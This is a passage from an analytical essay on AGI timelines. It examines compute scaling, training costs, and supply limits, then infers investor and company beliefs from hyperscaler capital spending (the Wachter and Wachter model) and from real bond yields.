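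That last condition may not hold, because algorithmic progress seems to depend on compute. Earlier research estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

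Two changes whose benefits grow with scale made up 88% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. One was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. In the study's experiments, a transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one, so a laboratory with a small budget would have gained much less from the switch.

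If this is right, the 38% is too low, because part of the algorithmic progress also came from spending more. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and leading models are many thousands of times larger, so the result rests on a long extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 4 to 8 each year, with margins of error from 1 to 10. The paper had too little data to test whether this rate depends on scale.

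Progress in hardware and methods also soon makes any given ability cheap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold each year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Much of the benefit of a very large budget is therefore getting an ability several years early.

### The bill for training

Training GPT-3 cost more than $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 cost an estimated $63 million in 2023, according to Wells. By early 2026 the leading runs cost about $500 million, and Bengio and colleagues report projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. From GPT-3 to the $500 million runs, the cost grew about 110-fold, or about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.5-fold a year for recent years. Tripling each year is a reasonable figure between the two.

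If the cost of a training run triples every year for five years, it grows 243-fold, so a $500 million run would become one costing about $120 billion. If the cost grew 2.3 times a year, the run would cost $32 billion, and at 3.5 times a year it would cost $263 billion.

The final training run is only a small part of what a laboratory spends to develop a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, less than 10% of it on the final training of the models it released. If the same proportion held, a laboratory with a $120 billion training run would spend about $1.2 trillion on research compute. The cost of chips leads to a similar figure. 80,000 Hours estimates that a $6 billion run needs a cluster of chips costing about $60 billion, so a $120 billion run would need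 one costing $1.2 trillion. That is more than Wachter and Wachter expect all five big technology firms combined to invest in 2027.

A company could afford this only if AI brought in trillions of dollars, which 80,000 Hours thinks is possible. Leading AI companies now have about $100 billion in annual revenue, and that figure has more than tripled each year for over four years. If that continued, it would reach about $10 trillion around 2030, just under a tenth of the world's annual output. After that, neither revenue nor the cost of training could triple many more times. After 11 years of tripling, a single training run would cost $89 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year. Growth in spending on training therefore has to slow, probably within a decade, and much sooner if the revenue fails to appear.

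GPT-5 does better than its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, though it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI expected growth in training compute to return to its earlier trend, though perhaps only briefly. Data centres had kept growing while training runs had not, so companies had the capacity for much larger runs.

### Are the present years unusually likely to produce AGI?

Some people conclude from this arithmetic that if AGI is coming in the next few decades, it is especially likely to come in the next few years. Todd has set out the argument in most detail, and the newsletter TheSequence makes a similar one. They argue that AI improves as compute and research effort grow, and that both are now growing very fast but cannot keep up that pace much past 2030. On this view, AGI is most likely to arrive while they are growing fastest. If it has not arrived by the time growth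 slows, the wait may be long.

Todd's case for a slowdown rests more on physical supply than on money. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. Their production has grown quickly so far because they have displaced phone chips. After about one more doubling, it will be able to grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. Those factories need lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Todd thinks that even at ASML's maximum output, chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, the compute available for AI would then grow by about 50% a year, compared with about threefold a year now.

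Growth in the research workforce is also limited. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and no field can increase its skilled workforce tenfold every four years for long. Todd estimates that if growth in compute and the research workforce both slow sharply, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

The chance of reaching AGI in a given year depends partly on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose AGI will need between one and ten more tenfold increases in effective compute, with each number equally likely. Each tenfold increase then has a 10% chance of being the one that produces AGI. At today's growth of about 12 times a year, one year covers slightly more than one tenfold increase, so the chance of reaching AGI that year would be about 11%. If growth fell to 2.5 times a year, the chance would be only about 4%.

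If AGI might need anything up to 50 tenfold increases, the present years would still be the most likely ones for it to arrive, but each would have only about a 2% chance. Todd therefore needs other evidence to show that AGI is likely soon, and not only more likely now than later, and relies mainly on trends in what AI can do. Todd roughly estimates a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else, but adds that these odds can shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

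The argument depends heavily on compute being the main driver of progress. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this, since they suggest that better methods, too, help mostly at large scale. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious, and report fairly broad agreement that standard pretraining and fine-tuning alone will not reach AGI. Models still need, among other things, a way to keep learning after training and a much larger working memory. They expect gradual changes to current methods to provide some of these, and say that a more radical change would be nearly impossible to predict.

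If AGI instead requires an idea no one has had yet, the yearly chance of finding it depends more on how many researchers are looking and how many experiments they run than on how fast those numbers are rising. When growth stops, the number of researchers stays at its peak, so 2033 could be as good a year for the discovery as 2028. Todd responds that ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so a constant number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. Other fields provide good evidence for this. One well-known estimate is that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. This is a reason to expect fewer small improvements each year, but it is weaker evidence about a rare breakthrough, which may not depend predictably on the number of researchers.

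Todd also assumes that AI does not take over the research before growth slows. If it does, the supply of human researchers would no longer limit progress, which could continue or speed up. Todd accepts this, and treats this automation as one of the main ways that AGI could arrive by 2030. But if AI systems became good enough to replace researchers only in 2035, progress could speed up again after several slow years, and the most likely period for AGI would be the late 2030s.

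The supply limits might also loosen. TSMC has spent about $150 billion on capital investment in the past five years, which is little compared with the revenue at stake if AI were earning trillions. The case for a slowdown around 2030 is therefore strongest if AI earns less than expected.

### Diminishing returns, data and power

In 2025, Cahn wrote that progress in new models had tapered off despite much larger training clusters. Later results have not supported this. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026, AI had solved nearly all of them.

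Financial returns could still diminish. Under the scaling law, each further gain costs more than the last, and customers may not value the gains enough to pay for them. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the spending does not produce revenue, companies may cut it sharply, and training compute would then grow much more slowly.

The gains may also be largest in tasks like mathematics and programming, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly. Many jobs consist largely of other work, such as deciding what a product should do or getting colleagues to agree. If a programmer spends half the day writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, the programmer's total output less than doubles. Billions more dollars could make AI superhuman at coding and still leave it well short of AGI. Todd considers this the best case against AGI by 2030, but thinks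 AI is also improving quickly at work that is harder to check, from a lower starting point.

In 2024, reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so laboratories could expand it far faster than their budgets grew. It now uses more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

Data is another possible limit. Training datasets have grown by about 2.5 times a year, far faster than people write new text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Money can't buy more of it, but compute can partly replace it. A laboratory can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematical problems, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. Without such a check, models trained repeatedly on their own output can stop improving or get worse. Compute is therefore a good substitute for human data in fields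 with easily checked answers, where AI is already strongest, but a slower and more expensive one elsewhere.

Electricity could also limit the build-out. Todd estimates that, at current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would bring that to 40%. Data centres already used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023. Since power is a small part of the cost of running AI, companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it. But they cannot build a power station or a transmission line in a few months, and local opposition can stop one.

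When supply is short, some of the money only pushes up prices. AI firms have been outbidding other buyers for memory chips, and consumer memory prices recently rose by more than 170% in a year, according to Wells.

None of this makes a sudden stop likely before 2030. Bengio and colleagues find that the compute used for each leading model could keep growing at its present rate until about then without hitting a fundamental limit in chips or energy. They add that experts disagree about what happens afterwards.

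### Could the money be delaying AGI?

A few critics think the boom may be delaying AGI. Cahn argues that the rush to scale up language models could make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years. The big laboratories offer doctoral students so much money that staying at university is very hard to justify. Inside the companies, researchers have reason to work on projects that produce results within one to three years, and office politics favours popular ideas over radical ones. If AGI needs a scientific discovery, concentrating so many people on one approach could make that discovery less likely.

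François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, said in a 2024 interview that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because its success led laboratories to stop publishing their best research and drew attention and money away from everything except language models. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in 2025 that AI had to some extent lost its way as it became a huge industry, and called for systems that learn continually from experience. Sutton objects to what the laboratories use compute for, not to how much they use. *The Bitter Lesson*, his well-known 2019 essay, argues that general methods which make use of more compute work best in the long run.

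Wells describes a 2025 study by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that young AI researchers at leading universities had been moving to company laboratories over the past decade. After the move, they produced less novel and less influential exploratory science. This fits Cahn's account, but the study is based on publications. Companies now keep much of their best work secret, so some of the apparent decline could be research that was never published. The study also cannot show what these researchers would have discovered if they had stayed at universities.

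Defenders of the laboratories can point to Denain and Wu's finding that most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, including experiments at various scales, tests of new ideas and models that never reach the public. They looked at OpenAI and two smaller companies from China, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had published their accounts before selling shares. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. A budget as large as OpenAI's can pay for a very wide range of experiments. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and 1% of that, or $500 million, is about what a leading training run cost at the start of the year.

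These figures show that the laboratories run many experiments, but not how many of them test radical ideas. Most could be tests of small changes to the same kind of model, and the total also includes compute for generating training data. A radical idea may also need years of someone's work, rather than more money, before it works well enough to look promising. Neural networks went through such a period, and a university group trained AlexNet on two graphics cards.

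Companies have a better record since then. Google developed the transformer, and OpenAI developed o1 just as many people thought progress from larger models was running out. Todd expects such advances to continue, because researchers notice when a method is reaching its limits and start looking for another. By Todd's count, a new source of progress has appeared every year or two, while advances as basic as the transformer or deep learning come about once a decade. The laboratories have clearly been good at finding the smaller kind. If AGI needs another of the larger kind, there are too few past cases to tell whether the boom has made one more or less likely.

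## What do the technology companies' spending plans imply about their beliefs?

Economists often infer what people believe from what they pay for, a method known as revealed preference, but this works only if they already know what those people want. Suppose someone pays $500 a year to insure a house against a flood that would do $50,000 of damage. If they care only about money, they must think the chance of a flood in any year is at least 1%. But if their bank required the policy, or they would pay several times the expected loss to stop worrying, they may think the chance is lower.

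This method has several advantages when applied to AI. The big cloud companies are risking enormous sums on chips that quickly lose value, so a company that expected powerful AI only in the 2040s would have no reason to buy chips for it now. The companies can see how fast their customers' use of AI is growing, and may also see new models early. Sarma and colleagues call the evidence from the companies' spending "the market weight signal" and treat it as a source of information separate from surveys, prediction markets and projections of computing power.

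### From spending to a productivity gain

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, have made the most careful attempt to infer the companies' beliefs from their spending. They ask how much more productive the AI sector must have become for $2.45 trillion of spending between 2024 and 2027 to make sense.

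Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output depends on its productivity, z, and its capital (equipment and buildings), K:

output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, so each extra machine earns less than the one before. Companies keep buying until the last machine just covers its cost. In the AI sector, that cost is 40 cents a year for every dollar of equipment: 25 cents for its loss of value and 15 cents for the return that investors require. If productivity jumps, every machine earns more, so companies buy more until the last one again earns 40 cents a year per dollar spent on it. In this model, that happens when capital has grown by the same factor as productivity, so companies that want three times as much equipment must think productivity has tripled.

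The calculation also needs a starting point. The five firms invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out, they owned $620 billion worth (155 ÷ 0.25). Let x be the factor by which productivity jumped. In the first year, the companies still have 75% of the old stock and must buy enough to reach x times the old stock. In each of the next three years, they replace the quarter of the new stock that wears out. As a multiple of the old stock, total spending is therefore

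2,452 ÷ 620 = (x − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25x = 1.75x − 0.75

which gives

x = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The five firms' capital spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, and the estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of that.

The required return of 15% cancels out, as long as it did not change during the boom. The rate at which equipment loses value matters more: if it is 15% a year instead of 25%, the firms started with $1,033 billion of equipment, and x falls to 2.2. The companies have raised their spending plans since the spring, but using the autumn guidance for 2026 changes x by less than 0.1. The research firm TrendForce expects spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies to grow by 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If the five American firms' spending grew at that rate, x would be about 2.9.

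In the model, "productivity" is broad enough to include the sector's workforce, so a sector that hired 2.7 times as many workers, with no better technology, would buy just as much equipment. A large rise in the prices customers were willing to pay would have a similar effect.

The model also treats the spending as a response to a jump that managers think happened before 2024. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter describes the companies as catching up with a boom that has "essentially already occurred". On this reading, their budgets up to 2027 reflect a high opinion of existing AI and don't require any view about AGI. The paper adds that the boom is visible in investment data but not yet in productivity data.

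### Where the larger growth figures come from

Before the boom, the AI sector produced about 3% of the economy's output. Multiplying a sector of that size by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP, on top of the roughly 19% that the economy would normally grow in seven years. Jessica Wachter compares the yearly effect to that of the 1990s information technology boom. The paper calls this its moderate scenario, and it is the only one that follows from the spending alone.

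The other scenarios include further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | AI-sector productivity, compared with before the boom | AI share of output | Added GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7× | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2× | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5× | 39% | 58% |

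Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% probability rather than inferring it from anyone's spending. They chose it because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain when its probability is one half. Jessica Wachter said on the call that "nobody knows", and that a coin flip is the best way to model this. But not knowing whether something will happen is a poor reason to give it even odds. The same reasoning would give even odds to a tenfold jump, or to a jump in any other year.

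The choice greatly affects the results. With a 10% chance of a further jump each year, the probabilities of the three scenarios would be 81%, 18% and 1%, and the average gain in GDP would fall from about 26% to between 8% and 9%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, recommends the moderate scenario as the benchmark for decisions and treats the other two as unlikely extremes. Under Wachter and Wachter's assumed odds, at least one further jump is three times as likely as none.

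The paper also gives two figures for how much higher GDP would be by 2030 in the singularity scenario, 58 percentage points in the abstract and about 40 in the introduction. The 58 is the increase once companies have installed all the equipment that the last jump makes worth buying, which would take several more years. The paper does not explain the 40, but it is roughly what the model's equations give for 2030 itself, when companies would still be installing that equipment.

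Even in the moderate scenario, investment falls from about $1.1 trillion in 2027 to $441 billion a year after 2030. It falls even though the companies were right about the 2.7-fold gain, because replacing equipment costs much less than expanding.

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter derive the chance of a jump from share prices. In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid yearly dividends worth about 1% of their share prices. Investors who want a return of about 8% after inflation must therefore expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A jump raises productivity by 169%, so a yearly chance of about 4% (0.07 ÷ 1.69) would produce average growth of 7%. At that rate, the chance of no jump in twenty years would be 44%.

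This 4% estimate is rough because it applies investors' expectations for 500 companies to the AI sector alone and attributes all the expected growth to AI, although dividends were growing long before the boom. If ordinary growth accounts for 2.5 of the 7 percentage points, the yearly chance falls below 3%. The abstract's figure of about 7% for long-term growth comes from the same calculation, but it is the AI sector's expected growth rate. The whole economy would approach that rate only when AI made up nearly all of output.

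### How much profit the equipment must earn

*The biggest bet in history* uses the same spending figures in a simpler calculation. It estimates that the five firms' $2.45 trillion of spending will leave them with equipment worth about $1.67 trillion at the end of 2027. At 40 cents a year per dollar of value, that equipment must earn about $670 billion a year in gross profit, meaning AI revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, but before subtracting the equipment's loss of value. If the equipment loses only 15% of its value a year and shareholders accept a return of 8%, the requirement falls to between $480 billion and $500 billion.

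American software developers cost their employers about $450 billion a year. If AI replaced all of them and its suppliers kept a third of the savings, the suppliers would collect only $150 billion a year. The essay therefore counts savings across all the jobs that AI could help with, and arrives at the 24% rise in productivity for 59% of American labour.

That 24% is probably too high. The calculation attributes all the spending to AI, but about a quarter would have happened anyway if the firms had kept investing at their 2022 rate. It also counts savings only in the United States, although these companies sell AI worldwide. If we exclude that quarter and assume half the revenue comes from abroad, the gain needed falls to about 9%. But suppliers may not keep a third of the savings, as the calculation assumes. If they kept a tenth, the gain needed would rise to about 30%.

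Both calculations give results far above the best-known sceptical estimate, the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 figure of about 0.7 percentage points added to total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Acemoglu started from the tasks that AI could do profitably, based on a 2024 view of its abilities, while Wachter and Wachter started from the companies' spending. *The biggest bet in history* puts its result at about 50 times Acemoglu's, but that compares a gain for 59% of labour with a gain for the whole economy. The ratio is 28 using the essay's economy-wide figures of 14% and 0.5%.

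Cahn went further in 2025, claiming that only AGI could justify the investments companies were proposing for the next decade. Companies were then talking about data centres that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts. At the $41 billion per gigawatt that Wachter and Wachter cite for a large AI campus, these plans would cost about $4 trillion and $10 trillion. If AI suppliers again keep a third of their customers' savings, and the equipment must earn 40 cents a year for each dollar spent on it, the 100-gigawatt plan would require savings of about $5 trillion a year, a little over 4% of world output. AI well short of AGI might produce that. The 250-gigawatt plan would require about $12 trillion a year, more than a tenth of world output, which is hard to imagine without something close to AGI. But these were only proposals, which companies can announce without committing the money.

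Cahn found the spending especially strange because AI progress had supposedly slowed. Cahn imagined two probabilities of AGI, one implied by total spending on data centres and the other by scientists' reasoning, and saw them moving apart. Later results contradicted the supposed slowdown, and revenue has also grown. Cahn counted about $17 billion a year for ChatGPT and Anthropic, while the leading AI companies now bring in about $100 billion.

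This episode gives some support to treating the companies' spending as a signal. The companies kept building while several well-known researchers were moving their AGI forecasts later, and progress in 2026 was closer to what the companies had bet on. But this is only one case, and the new data centres helped cause that progress, so the companies may not have known anything special in advance.

Cahn also thought that Microsoft and Amazon seemed to want to sell existing AI, while Oracle, Meta and the data-centre company CoreWeave were betting on AGI. According to the October guidance that Fitzgerald collected, Microsoft and Amazon together plan to spend $390 billion in 2026. Meta and Oracle together plan to spend $225–240 billion, counting Oracle's year to May 2027. If Cahn was right about their aims, most of this spending comes from companies that have a reason for it other than AGI.

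### How far is a 2.7-fold gain from AGI?

A 2.7-fold gain in one sector could come from better coding assistants, cheaper customer service and more effective advertising. Jessica Wachter expects the gain to be real, but she thinks of AI as "a tool like other tools" and expects that people will always have a role.

Wachter and Wachter also apply their model to a much more ambitious forecast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Wachter and Wachter treat this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times what the AI sector would produce after the first 2.7-fold jump, so it would take roughly three more jumps of the same size, one more than even the singularity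 scenario includes.

This comparison doesn't show that the companies disbelieve in AGI, because spending can reflect a chance of a jump as well as a jump that has already happened. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning next year is proportional to

z × (1 − p + p × J^(2/3))^(3/2)

where z is today's productivity, p is the chance of a jump by next year, and J is the size of that jump. Wachter and Wachter set p close to zero and explain the extra equipment by a 2.7-fold rise in z. But other beliefs lead to the same purchases. Suppose that z had not risen at all, and that managers saw some chance each year of reaching Amodei's $52 trillion by the next. That would be a 60-fold jump from the sector's output before the boom. A yearly chance of 6.5% would then be enough to make 2.7 times as much equipment worth owning.

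A yearly chance of 6.5% adds up to about 24% over four years, so in this simple model the hope of AGI could justify the whole build-out even if managers thought AGI probably would not arrive in that time. Because AI already brings in revenue, the chance they would need is even smaller. The spending totals alone therefore cannot show whether managers are counting on a near-certain moderate gain, a small chance of an enormous one, or a mixture of the two.

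If managers were confident enough in AGI to see an even chance of the 60-fold jump by next year, the same formula suggests it would be worth owning about 23 times as much equipment as in 2022, or $14 trillion worth. No company could get the chips or electricity for that, so the absence of such spending is only weak evidence that managers doubt AGI. Still, moderate hopes would more than justify their actual plans.

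### Other reasons to spend

All these inferences assume that the companies invest sensibly and for profit. When a listener on the conference call pointed this out, Jessica Wachter agreed but defended the assumption, saying that the largest American companies had invested quite successfully over the past 20 years. The host, Teddy Downey, answered that they had grown largely by buying other companies, and that Meta's spending on the metaverse, a virtual world, had been a spectacular failure. Meta's managers presumably believed the metaverse would succeed, so a company's spending can reflect a belief that turns out to be wrong.

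A race can also make companies spend more than the technology is worth to them as a group. In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when the winner of a research race takes the whole market, competitors together invest more than they would if they cooperated. Suppose five companies are competing for a market worth $1 trillion and each thinks it has a 40% chance of winning. Each could sensibly spend up to $400 billion by its own estimate, so together they could spend $2 trillion. An observer who took that total as the market's value would get twice the true figure.

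Wachter and Wachter reply by repeating their calculation for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor.

| Company | Spending in 2022, $ billion | Spending 2024–2027, $ billion | Implied productivity jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0× |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5× |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1× |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6× |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1× |

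They conclude that the implied jump is large even for single companies. This answers the worry that a large total might hide modest plans at each firm, but it leaves out the customers that a sole survivor would take from its rivals. On these figures, Amazon is aiming for the largest stock of equipment, about $510 billion worth. That is less than the $620 billion worth that all five companies together had in 2022, so a company that expected to take over the whole 2022 market could justify its present plans without any gain in productivity.

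No company can expect that, since a cloud business cannot take over Amazon's warehouses or all of Meta's advertising. The example shows only that hopes of winning customers from rivals could explain a good part of the 2.7. Windfall Trust likewise concludes that the figure is too high if the companies are overbuilding to keep others out of the market.

Companies may also spend heavily on AI because they fear losing out, which Sarma and colleagues consider a serious alternative to a sincere forecast of AGI. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI will arrive within a few years, and that being without it would then destroy $3 trillion of the company's value. Spending $150 billion on chips to prevent that loss would be reasonable, even though the company is 95% sure that AGI isn't coming so soon. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a similar argument in a September 2025 interview.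 He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk if superintelligence came early.

The fear need not involve AGI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) notes that a cloud company that stops investing may lose business customers and its partnerships with AI developers. Defensive spending can protect existing sales and still earn a poor return on the new equipment, so a forecaster can't infer optimism from the amount spent alone.

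*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares the capital spending of seven leading technology firms over the past decade and finds no comparable increase at Apple, which is also very rich. Plenty of cash is therefore not enough to make a company build heavily for AI, which counts against the suggestion that these companies spend so much because they have few other attractive uses for their cash. However, Apple has less reason to build data centres because it does not rent out computing power.

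Spare cash also explains less of the spending as the companies borrow more. Meta raised $29.9 billion from bonds in November 2025, and in February 2026 Oracle announced a plan to raise $50 billion by selling bonds and shares. By October 2026, the spending was reducing the companies' cash flow, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that worries about the spending contributed to a $1 trillion fall in the value of the Nasdaq 100 share index. Borrowing to invest shows more conviction on the managers' part than spending idle cash, but many shareholders evidently don't share that conviction. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so his opinion can largely decide its budget.

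Some of the spending is to fill orders customers have already placed. By the spring of 2026, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business had contracts for about $1.6 trillion of services they had yet to deliver. A company with a signed contract can build a data centre without any opinion about AGI, as long as it believes the customer will pay. Oracle risks even less when its customers pay for the chips.

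These contracts complicate Sarma and colleagues' warning that the biggest investors' budgets may merely repeat their own forecasts. Amazon, the largest spender, says little to investors about AGI, and its budget clearly does not repeat its own predictions. But part of what it is building is for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have promised to buy the capacity and whose leaders expect AGI soon. Amazon's budget therefore partly reflects their forecasts, so treating it as separate evidence that AGI is near would count the laboratories' opinion twice.

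### Could the companies believe more than they spend?

Wachter and Wachter argue that 2.7 may be too low as a measure of what managers believe. Managers may be cautious, or prefer to keep their companies as they are. A company with little competition might build less than it could in order to keep prices high. The calculation also assumes that the last dollar invested earns only its required return. If the companies expect more than that, they must believe in a larger jump.

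The method may also understate the implied jump. It assumes that the companies bought most of the extra equipment in 2024, so that much of the later spending only replaces worn-out equipment. But they spent $226 billion in 2024 and may spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter estimate that moving the purchases to the later years raises the implied jump to between 3.4 and 5.0. They also leave out xAI and several smaller data-centre companies, whose spending would bring the 2027 total to $1.22 trillion.

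The implied jump also depends on the starting point. Some of the $155 billion that the firms spent in 2022 paid for warehouses, offices and ordinary servers. If half of it did, and this ordinary spending continued at the same rate, the firms began with only $310 billion of AI equipment, and the implied jump is about 4.4.

The slides call 2.7 a lower bound in one place and an upper bound in another. It is a lower bound on what managers must believe if they are investing sensibly, and an upper bound on the true gain if they have been too optimistic. However, if the companies are already building for jumps they think may come after 2027, the jump that has already happened must be smaller than 2.7.

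Shortages of chips, electricity and building sites could also prevent a company that became much more confident about AGI from spending much more for a year or two, so its spending might not reflect that confidence. Because chips lose their value so quickly, present spending reveals very little about whether managers expect AGI in the 2030s.

In the model, budgets for 2028 would show more clearly how likely managers think another jump is. If they saw no prospect of one, they would invest only about $417 billion that year, to replace worn-out equipment. If they saw an even chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029, they would invest about $1.7 trillion. Real budgets will be harder to interpret, because data centres take years to build and companies have already signed contracts for 2028. But a budget well above what those contracts require would be better evidence of a belief in further jumps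 than any of the companies' spending so far.

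## Do bond and share prices show that investors expect AGI?

The spending plans of the big technology companies reflect the opinions of a few managers, most of whom sell AI. Interest rates on long-term government bonds depend on a much larger group, including pension funds, insurers, banks and households, few of which have an AI product to promote. A US government bond pays the same whether OpenAI succeeds or fails. If these savers expected AGI to transform the economy within 30 years, economic theory suggests that they would save differently today, which would change interest rates.

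### How AGI could raise interest rates

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. The real yield is what remains after inflation. The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure the real interest rate fairly directly.

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in ten years, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then, and no reason to save if they expect humanity to die out. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, which pushes interest rates up.

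The formula comes from the choice between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year at a real interest rate r. People adjust their saving until the two are equally attractive:

value of $1 now = (1 + r) × patience × chance of survival × value of $1 next year

Economists often assume that when spending rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about σ%. If σ is 1, doubling someone's spending halves the value of an extra dollar to them. For small changes, the condition then simplifies to

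r = ρ + δ + σ × g

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the yearly growth of consumption. A high σ means that people dislike having much more to spend in some years than in others. Some economists write the last term as g divided by people's willingness to shift consumption over time, which is equivalent because that willingness is 1 ÷ σ.

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With no risk of extinction, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. They chose 30% because researchers often use it to define "explosive" growth. Extinction risk has a smaller effect. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which adds one percentage point to the rate.

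These examples assume that everyone is certain about the future. Suppose instead that investors see some chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in five years and stay there. With the same values of ρ and σ, the real yield on a ten-year bond would be:

| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth raises bond yields by much less than a fifth of what certainty would. If the growth happens, bondholders will be rich and will hardly care about the bond's payment, so the bond's price today depends mostly on how useful the payment will be if the growth doesn't happen. Bond yields are therefore a good test of whether investors are confident that explosive growth is coming, but a poor test of whether they think it has a one-in-ten chance.

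Like returns on investment, bond yields depend on when AI spreads through the economy. If it took 20 years to spread after AGI arrived, the yield on a ten-year bond might barely change.

### Does the theory fit the evidence?

Economists have long disagreed about whether real interest rates rise with growth, and many earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues blame this partly on poor measurement, because researchers had to guess how much inflation people expected. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), their paper, uses inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, along with forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries. High long-term real rates tended to come before faster growth, and real rates rose when forecasters expected more growth. But none of these countries has ever had growth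 near 30%, so applying the relationship to AGI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

No one can measure how markets respond to a risk of human extinction, but some studies show how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that bond traders take extinction from AI seriously enough to change what they buy.

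*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises another objection, that growth "is not really one thing". If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would soon matter much less to them. But if it produced new goods, such as a treatment that adds 30 healthy years of life, people might want to save as much as possible to afford them. Growth could then be very fast without raising interest rates much.

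### Real yields in 2022 and 2026

At the end of 2022, the real yield on 10-year and 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. The 30-year yield had been below zero as recently as that March, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, and that investors did not consider it highly likely within 30 to 50 years. They wrote that either investors were right and such AI was a long way off, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that real rates would rise.

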